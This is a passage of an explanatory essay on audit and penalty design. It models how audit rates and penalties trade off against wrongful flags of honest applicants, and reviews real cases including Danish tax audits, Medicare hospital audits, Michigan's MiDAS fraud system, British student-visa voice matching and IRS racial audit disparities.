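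With these numbers, the last faker gives up at an audit rate of about 16%. By then, about 12% of qualified people have decided not to apply, because the risk of a wrongful flag makes the loan worth less to them than their alternative. A lender that looked only at its applicants would miss this loss, and might even believe that its audits hardly affected qualified people, because it would wrongly flag fewer than 4% of those who still applied.

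The best audit rate can be high. In a second simulation, with 12,000 people, the lender could choose its rule as well as its audit rate, and faking cost applicants very little. The lender's objective peaked at an audit rate of about 80%. Welfare, which also counted the harm to people wrongly accused, peaked at about 75%. The researchers chose all the costs and error rates, so the five-point gap is weak evidence about real lenders.

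In this simulation, an honest person's risk of being wrongly flagged depends on how much of their score comes from the fakeable feature. At those peaks, the paper's settings imply that someone with a typical qualified applicant's features would be wrongly flagged about one time in three. Frequent audits still do better in the simulation because the fakeable feature predicts well and would be nearly useless without them. Applicants might not favour frequent audits, especially those who could have qualified on the other feature alone.

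### Fewer checks or milder penalties

A lender can deter fakers with many checks and a mild penalty or with few checks and a severe one. Fewer checks flag fewer honest applicants, but the larger penalty hurts each flagged applicant more.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti compare a private firm's choice with that of a planner who also counts the harm to people wrongly accused. They measure this harm with a function that rises faster than the penalty. In the example above, we can set the harm to Δ²/2. The gain from faking is still 0.8, so the lender needs an audit rate of 0.8/Δ. Auditing everyone would cost 0.25 per applicant, and lower rates would cost proportionally less.

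| Stakes Δ | Audit rate | Honest applicants flagged | Harm to each one flagged | Expected harm per qualified applicant | Firm's objective | Objective minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 2 | 0.4 | 0.80 | **0.60** |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | 8 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 10% | 5% | 32 | 1.6 | **0.95** | 0.15 |

The firm maximizes its accuracy minus the cost of audits. That difference keeps rising with the penalty, so a firm that ignores the harm to applicants chooses the largest penalty the law allows. The planner chooses stakes of 2 and audits 40% of applications. Moving from there to stakes of 8 would let a lender truthfully advertise that it flags three-quarters fewer honest people, but it would also quadruple the expected harm to a qualified applicant.

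For this form of harm, the planner's choice is

Δ\* = √[2(qα + c_a) / (κqα)],

where c_a is the cost of auditing everyone and κ is the weight on wrongful harm, here 1. With qα and c_a both 0.25, this gives 2. The gain from faking does not appear in the formula. If forging became free, so that the gain rose from 0.8 to 1, the planner would raise the audit rate from 40% to 50% and leave the penalty alone. If audits became free instead, the planner would cut the stakes to about 1.4 and audit 57% of applications.

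A cap on penalties could bring the firm's choice into line with the planner's. With a cap of 2, a firm that wanted to stop all faking would have to audit 40% of applications. Requiring the firm to compensate people for wrongful flags would also work in principle, but someone would have to determine which flags were wrong.

### Why economists once favoured severe penalties

The firm's choice is the one associated with Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of the 1968 article behind the case for audits. The argument for high fines and few checks treats a fine as a transfer that costs society nothing.

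The argument for setting the fine at its maximum fails if people dislike risk. Polinsky and Shavell (1979) first showed that the best fine may then be well below the maximum, because even a small chance of a ruinous fine is a burden. In their basic case, only people who broke the rule bear that burden. If enforcers make mistakes, people who followed the rule bear it too, which generally lowers the best fine further when people are risk-averse.

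The disagreement between the firm and the planner also depends on harm to honest applicants growing faster than the penalty. If harm grew in proportion to the penalty, rare severe penalties and frequent mild ones would do these applicants the same expected harm. The planner would then also choose the severe penalty, because it requires fewer audits. Faster growth seems plausible for applicants with few savings, for whom a $500 fine may be an inconvenience but a $5,000 fine may mean losing their home.

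But the model assumes that harm grows faster than the penalty only for people wrongly accused. It assumes that applicants deciding whether to fake, or whether to apply at all, weigh the penalty in proportion to its size. By that measure, a qualified person expects 0.6 in every row of the table. If qualified applicants also took the faster-growing harm into account, many would refuse to apply to the lender with the severe penalty, which would give that lender its own reason to reduce the penalty. Fakers would also fear severe penalties more, so fewer audits would deter them.

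Uniformly severe penalties also give someone who is going to offend anyway no reason to stop at a minor offence, as Polinsky and Shavell explain. A borrower who was going to lie would have no reason to add only $1,000 to their income if inventing a job carried the same penalty. Penalties that rise with the size of the lie avoid this, and they are less harsh on someone whose honest arithmetic mistake looks like a small lie. However, they may be too mild to stop small exaggerations.

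### Appeals, hidden audits and repeat applicants

Neither the population model nor the audit model lets a wrongly flagged person appeal. In the example with stakes of 4 and an audit rate of 20%, a qualified applicant loses 0.4 on average to wrongful flags. Suppose appeals cleared 80% of the honest people flagged, and each of those people lost 0.5 in time and delay. The average loss would fall to 0.1 × (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.12. If one in ten flagged fakers also won an appeal, with the same loss of 0.5, the lender would have to raise its audit rate only from 20% to about 22%. Appeals are worthwhile on these numbers because honest people win them eight times as often as fakers. Applicants with little time or no paperwork would win less often, whether or not they were honest.

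Both models also assume that applicants know the risk they face. Suppose the lender keeps its audit rate secret and applicants think it is half the true rate. The lender then has to audit 40% of applications to stop faking, and it flags 20% of honest applicants instead of 10%. Qualified people keep applying because they also underestimate their own risk, and their true expected payoff is 0.2. If applicants overestimated the rate, the lender could audit less, but if they believed it was above 50%, qualified people would stay away too.

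Honest people who apply repeatedly risk a wrongful flag each time. At a false-flag rate of 10%, someone who applies once a year has a 41% chance of at least one wrongful flag within five years, if the errors are independent. But the same people may be flagged repeatedly. A detector that treats irregular pay as a sign of gaming could flag the same freelancer every year and never flag a salaried neighbour, so an average rate of 10% could mean that a tenth of honest people are flagged every time they apply.

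Applying to several lenders helps both honest applicants and fakers. If five lenders each independently catch 80% of fakes, a faker who tries all five has a 67% chance of getting past at least one. Lenders could prevent this by sharing their flags, but then the other four would also reject an honest borrower whom the first had wrongly flagged.

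## What checks have done in practice

In the models so far, applicants know their chance of getting caught and weigh it correctly. Taxpayers, hospitals and people claiming benefits mostly don't know it, and many of their errors are honest. Field studies can test whether imperfect checks still change their behavior. Official reviews of fraud systems show what happened to people the systems misclassified.

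### Whether imperfect checks deter

The clearest evidence on deterrence comes from Denmark. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax agency thoroughly audited a random half of them and none of the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

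In the audits reported in *Unwilling or unable to cheat*, the evasion rate was 0.3% for income that a third party, such as an employer, also reported to the agency, and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties report 95% of all income in Denmark. If these evasion rates apply to those shares, the other 5% of income accounts for almost nine-tenths of the evasion.

NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) concludes that rich countries have little tax evasion mainly because third-party reporting makes cheating difficult, and less because taxpayers are reluctant to cheat. That is good news for a lender who can compare payslips with payroll records. However, the researchers randomised the audits and letters, not the type of income. People who want to hide income may choose work that lets them, so the gap between 0.3% and 37% probably overstates what a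 new reporting rule would achieve.

The randomised parts support the theory of audits more directly. Kleven and colleagues found that people the agency had audited declared substantially more self-reported income afterwards. Letters threatening an audit also increased the income people declared, and the increase was larger when the letters stated a higher chance of an audit. People therefore respond to the probability of an audit they believe they face, as the models assume, and an institution can change that belief by sending a letter.

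*Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) compares face-to-face American audits with cheaper postal ones. Face-to-face audits generally had strong positive effects on later compliance, but postal audits sometimes reduced it. Someone who gets a false claim past a postal audit may conclude that the agency doesn't check carefully, though other explanations are possible.

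### Audits of American hospitals

Medicare, the American public insurer, audited hospitals on a much larger scale. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2024) studies a programme in which four private firms looked for unnecessary hospital stays. Each firm covered its own region and kept 9% to 12.5% of the money it reclaimed. An algorithm flagged suspicious claims, and then a nurse or medical coder usually read the file. In 2011, 57% of these manual reviews found nothing wrong, 37% found that Medicare had paid too much, and 6% found that it had paid too little.

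Hospitals that attract audits differ from those that don't, so Shi compares hospitals within 100 miles of a boundary between two firms' regions. One hospital in Oklahoma had 1.44% of its admissions audited, while its neighbours across the Kansas border averaged 5.42%. Shi predicts each hospital's audit rate from the rates of other hospitals in the same state, so that the hospital's own conduct doesn't drive the result. Before the programme expanded in 2011, admissions had followed similar trends on both sides of the boundaries.

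Raising the 2011 audit rate by one percentage point reduced admissions by 1.1% that year and by 1.9% in 2012. Most of the drop was in stays of two days or less, which policymakers had identified as the main source of waste. The table shows the effect of that increase on one hospital, up to 2015. Medicare later offered to return some of the money if hospitals dropped their appeals, so Shi calculates the savings with and without that repayment.

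| | Medicare returns 68% of what it reclaimed | Medicare keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| Fees paid to the audit firms | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| Payments reclaimed | $232,000 | $721,000 |
| Total savings, including stays that never happened | $2.08 million | $2.57 million |
| Savings per dollar spent on audits | $24 | $29 |
| Share of savings from deterrence | 89% | 72% |
| Hospitals' compliance costs per $1,000 saved | $218 | $178 |

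Medicare had judged the programme only by the payments it recovered, which left out most of its value. Deterrence saved between about $2.60 and $8 for every dollar reclaimed, depending on the assumption used. By Shi's account, the Danish audits deterred 42 cents of evasion per dollar of adjustment. Hospitals may account for part of the difference because they submit thousands of similar claims and can learn something about the rest when one is denied.

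This deterrence did not depend on severe penalties. A hospital that failed an audit only had to repay what it had received, unless the firm suspected fraud and referred the case. Repayment still left the hospital with a loss, because it had already paid for the treatment. Suppose a stay brings in $10,000 and costs $9,000 to provide, and the hospital has a 4% chance of having to repay the $10,000. The expected repayment is $400, which is less than the $1,000 margin, so the stay remains profitable. Only stays with a margin below $400 become unprofitable. A modest audit rate with mild penalties can therefore deter the least profitable stays and leave most of the others, which fits a fall of about 2%.

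Much of the waste was also error rather than faking. Spending usually drops almost at once after crackdowns on Medicare fraud, but here admissions took about two years to reach their new level. Shi suggests that hospitals needed the time to improve how they decided whom to admit. Hospitals that faced more audits were more likely to install software that checks whether a stay is medically necessary, by 2.2 percentage points in 2012 for each extra point of auditing. Admissions stayed low even after Medicare scaled the audits back. Hospitals may have kept using the software or feared that auditors, who could look back three years, would return.

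Shi tests whether audits saved money by keeping sick people out of hospital, using a 2013 rule that exempted a stay from these audits if it spanned two midnights. A patient who reached a Florida emergency department just after midnight was less likely to have a stay that spanned two midnights than one who arrived just before, so admitting that patient carried a higher risk of an audit. Under the rule, hospitals admitted after-midnight patients less often, by 0.7 percentage points, and placed correspondingly more of them under observation. Among those with moderately severe conditions, the chance of admission fell by as much as a quarter. Neither after-midnight patients overall nor those with moderately severe conditions returned to hospital more often within 30 days.

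Return visits are a limited measure of health because the Florida data don't record deaths after discharge. The hospitals near the boundaries were also smaller and more rural than average. Shi's estimate that the programme saved over $9 billion nationally requires strong assumptions.

The Danish and American studies support the idea that imperfect checks reduce false or unjustified claims. The case for better detection also depends on the institution responding by lowering its standards. Neither study tests this, because the tax rules and the definition of a necessary stay did not become more lenient as compliance improved.

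### What it costs to prove a true claim

Well-run hospitals had compliance costs too. In a 2012 industry survey, 76% of hospitals said the audits had increased their administrative burden. In Shi's data, an extra percentage point of auditing raised administrative costs by 1.5%, but only for about a year. This suggests that most of the spending was on software, training and consultants rather than on answering the auditors' letters.

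Arkansas provides an unusually direct test of what happens when eligible households, which have no administrative staff, have to keep proving that they are eligible. From June 2018, the state required some adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, to report 80 hours a month of work or similar activity, or show that they were exempt. About 18,000 people lost their coverage within months. Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, surveyed about 6,000 low-income adults in Arkansas and three comparison states. More than 95% of the people subject to the policy seemed to meet the requirement already or to qualify for an exemption.

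Among Arkansans aged 30 to 49, the group the state targeted, the share without insurance rose from 10.5% in 2016 to 14.5% in 2018. The survey found no significant change in employment. About a third of the people subject to the policy had not heard of it. The survey was conducted by telephone and nobody checked the answers against payroll records, but the 95% figure could be substantially too high without changing the conclusion.

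These people lost their insurance because the state treated a missing report as evidence that they didn't qualify, not because a detector accused them of anything. A false-flag rate that counted only accusations would therefore be zero for this group. Social burden, which measures the effort needed to be accepted, would at least include the time spent filing reports, but not the harm to people who never learned that they had to file them.

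Michigan's unemployment system shows a similar pattern, though the evidence is less direct. Bridge Michigan reported in 2021 that claimants' unintentional errors caused 78% of the state's improper benefit denials in the previous year, the highest rate in the country. The share of jobless residents who qualified for benefits had fallen from 40% to 27% by 2019. The state had also tightened its eligibility rules, so the difficulty of the process can explain only part of that fall.

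A check can delay honest applicants even when it asks nothing of them. In April 2025, the US Social Security Administration began running a fraud check on benefit claims made by phone. The following month, Nextgov reported from an internal document that the agency had found only two claims with a high probability of fraud among more than 110,000, and that the check had slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25%. The check may have found little because it deterred fraud, so the two cases don't prove that it was useless. But nobody had measured how common phone fraud was before the check began, so the agency couldn't tell whether it had deterred enough fraud to justify the delay.

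### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide who had committed fraud. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a 2018 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how the system worked. The ruling decided whether a case brought by five claimants could go ahead, and it took the details from their complaint.

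MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports. Employers often reported wages for a whole quarter, so the system divided the total evenly across the weeks. If someone earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, lost their job, and claimed benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter, they truthfully reported no income for those seven weeks. MiDAS divided the $6,000 by 13 and counted about $462 as income in each of them.

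According to the complaint, the process then went as follows:

1. The system sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, without explaining the reason for the suspicion. One question asked whether they had intentionally given false information.
2. If they chose certain answers, or didn't reply within ten days, the system found that they had committed fraud.
3. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount. It could take the money from wages and tax refunds.
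4. The claimant had 30 days to appeal.

The questionnaires went to online accounts that many people had stopped using because their benefits had ended as much as six years earlier. Some learned of the fraud finding only when the government seized their tax refund, long after the deadline for an appeal. One claimant received a demand for a $29,000 penalty a year after her benefits, with no earlier notice. Another was evicted after the agency denied her new claim because of a fraud finding she hadn't known about.

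The state's own reviews found that most of the fraud findings were wrong. In the first batch of 22,427 computer-only cases, the error rate was 93%, as Associated Press (2017) reported. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for all the cases that nobody had appealed:

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Reversed | Approximate number reversed |
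|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

These percentages are shares of flags that were wrong, not false-flag rates.

In most of the cases it reversed, the agency said, claimants had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud, so the computer may have correctly detected overpayments but mistaken them for fraud. Partway through the review of cases that staff had handled, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of reversals to averaged wages. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages, which many didn't, so it probably also reversed a few cases of real fraud.

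Michigan is evidence against the view that a severe penalty can make up for an inaccurate check. A penalty deters lying only if people who tell the truth are less likely to receive it. For people who had worked part of a quarter, averaging their wages over the whole quarter produced the same discrepancy whether they had truthfully reported no income for the weeks they claimed benefits or had hidden wages from those weeks. Polinsky and Shavell's formula multiplies the penalty by the difference between the catch rate and the false-flag rate. That difference was close to zero for this group, so even a severe penalty would have deterred little lying. The penalty could still ruin people, since someone who had received $5,000 in benefits owed $25,000.

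Human checks were of limited help. Investigators had looked at 22,589 of the cases, and the agency still reversed 44% of those findings. That is about half the reversal rate for the computer alone, but the agency didn't choose at random which cases to refer, so the investigators may have received stronger ones. They also worked with the same averaged wages as the computer, so checking its conclusions against those figures couldn't show them that the figures were wrong.

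Appeals were accurate, but few people used them. A state audit found that judges upheld fraud findings in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But appeals resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. If claimants won 92% of those, appeals corrected roughly 4,600 findings, while the later review reversed about 44,000 that nobody had appealed. People who did appeal also had to wait, and the backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015 (FOX 17, 2016).

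Redress took a decade and reached a minority of the people affected. The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, and a Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settlement in 2017 made the new practices binding. The agency refunded $20.8 million after its review. In January 2024, a state court approved a further $20 million settlement, according to Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims in Bauserman* (2024). Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers' *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* (2024) reports that more than 3,000 people share that settlement, an average of less than $6,700 each before legal fees. In the federal case, the agency's supervisors won because the procedures had not violated any clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

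The agency later made both kinds of error. During the pandemic it paid up to $8.5 billion on fraudulent claims, according to the Detroit Free Press. It also agreed to seek $55 million to settle a lawsuit by workers who said it had ordered them to repay pandemic benefits before deciding their appeals (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2024). The fraud losses show why agencies are tempted to automate fraud findings, but they don't show that Michigan was wrong to stop doing so, because emergency programmes attracted fraud in many places.

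### Voice matching and British student visas

The British government relied on a more sophisticated detector than Michigan's to decide which foreign students had cheated in an English test. In 2014, the BBC programme *Panorama* filmed stand-ins taking the test for visa applicants. Educational Testing Service, the American company that ran the test, then used voice-recognition software to look for the same voice in recordings under different names, and had trained listeners confirm the matches.

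The National Audit Office, which scrutinises British public spending, examined the case in 2019. Of 58,458 tests taken in Britain between 2011 and 2014, the company had classified 58% as invalid, meaning it believed a stand-in had taken them, and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office cancelled visas based on these results. It lacked the expertise to check them and at first did not ask for an independent opinion. By 2019 it had forcibly removed about 2,500 people.

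Peter French, a forensic speech expert whom the Home Office later consulted, estimated that the listeners would have kept the false-flag rate well below 1%. If 25,000 of the tests were honest, a 1% rate would have wrongly flagged 250 of them, out of about 34,000 invalid results. When cheating is this common, nearly all flags can be right, the reverse of the examples in the first section.

But that estimate covers only errors in matching voices. If a test centre stored a stand-in's recording under the wrong candidate's name, the software could match the voice correctly and still identify an innocent person. Accused students argued that this had happened, and many couldn't obtain their recordings to prove it. As in Michigan, the people reviewing the match could not correct an error in the underlying record.

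At first, many students could appeal only after leaving the country. By 2019 the courts had heard about 12,500 appeals, and students had won about 3,600. That is far more than 250, but people can win an immigration appeal on other grounds, so these wins are not a count of false flags. Judges disagreed about the evidence. In 2016, in *SM and Qadir*, a tribunal found "multiple frailties" in the government's evidence and ruled for both students, though it accepted that the evidence was enough to require an answer from them. In 2022, in *DK and RK*, the tribunal called the government's evidence amply sufficient to require an answer.

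The National Audit Office could not establish how many innocent people the government had penalised. It saw a risk that some had lost their fees and their right to stay without a fair chance to clear their names. A more accurate detector wrongly flags fewer people, but those people have a harder time winning their cases because judges have good reason to believe the detector.

### Who gets checked

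An agency's choice of what to look for can also concentrate checks on one group. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines about 148 million American tax returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits. The Internal Revenue Service doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood.

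The method starts from the share of the population that is Black, about 12%, and adjusts it for each clue. Suppose a taxpayer's first name and surname are each twice as common among Black people as among others, and Black people are three times as likely to live in the taxpayer's neighbourhood. Multiplying the starting odds of 12 to 88 by 2 × 2 × 3 gives 144 to 88, a probability of 62%. This treats the clues as independent within each racial group, which they probably aren't. Elzayn and colleagues therefore checked the probabilities against about 2.5 million taxpayers in North Carolina whose voter records stated their race, and found them reasonably accurate.

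They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first counts the taxpayer above as 62% of a Black taxpayer and 38% of a non-Black one. This understates the gap, because among people with the same estimated probability, the IRS audited those who were actually Black more often. The second fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability rises from 0 to 1. This overstates the gap, because among people of the same race, the IRS audited those with a higher estimated probability more often. The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates, 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

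Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. By the first method, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of others. Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others at every level of underreported tax, so differences in how much people owed don't fully explain the gap.

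To find out why, they simulated different ways of choosing whom to audit. They used nearly 72,000 returns that the IRS had audited at random, so they knew what a thorough audit of each would find. In each simulation, they audited 1.45% of EITC claimants, the same share as the IRS did.

| How the agency chooses EITC claimants to audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
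| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing what audits target reverses the racial gap. Audits aimed at credits mostly catch people who wrongly claim a child, an error that was more common among Black claimants (27%) than among other claimants (16%). The rules about which adult can claim a child are complicated, so some of these errors are surely honest. Audits aimed at total underpayment mostly catch people who hide business income, and the claimants who hid the most were disproportionately not Black.

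Better prediction would narrow the gap somewhat, because the gap was wider with predicted overclaims than with actual ones. It would not close the gap, because even if the IRS knew exactly who had overclaimed credits, it would audit Black claimants nearly twice as often. The real selection system is confidential, so the simulations can't prove that its target caused the gap. But public documents describe the main EITC audit programme as a search for people who don't qualify for credits, and the simulation with that target comes closest to the actual audit rates.

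An audit can also cost these taxpayers a credit they are entitled to. The IRS conducts 94% of EITC audits by post, and about two-thirds take place before it pays the refund. It generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time. An eligible parent who misses the letter or can't find a school record loses the money, just as someone who claimed a nonexistent child would. Beer and colleagues also found that postal audits could reduce later compliance.

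Cost helps to explain why the IRS looks for overclaimed credits. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. If the IRS chose people by predicted total underpayment instead, the share of audits involving such income would rise from 3% to 93%, and the average cost of an audit would rise from about $33 to $345. Each audit would find $10,164 on average, compared with $5,952 when the IRS looks for overclaimed credits. If the number of audits stayed the same, the extra $4,200 found per audit would easily justify the extra $310 in cost.

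With the same budget, the IRS could carry out only about a tenth as many of the more expensive audits, and they would find less in total unless it could pick out much larger underpayments. But fewer people would face an audit or have to wait for a refund they needed. The case for more expensive audits is stronger if the agency can also shift audit spending between income groups. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an extra dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for the lower half.
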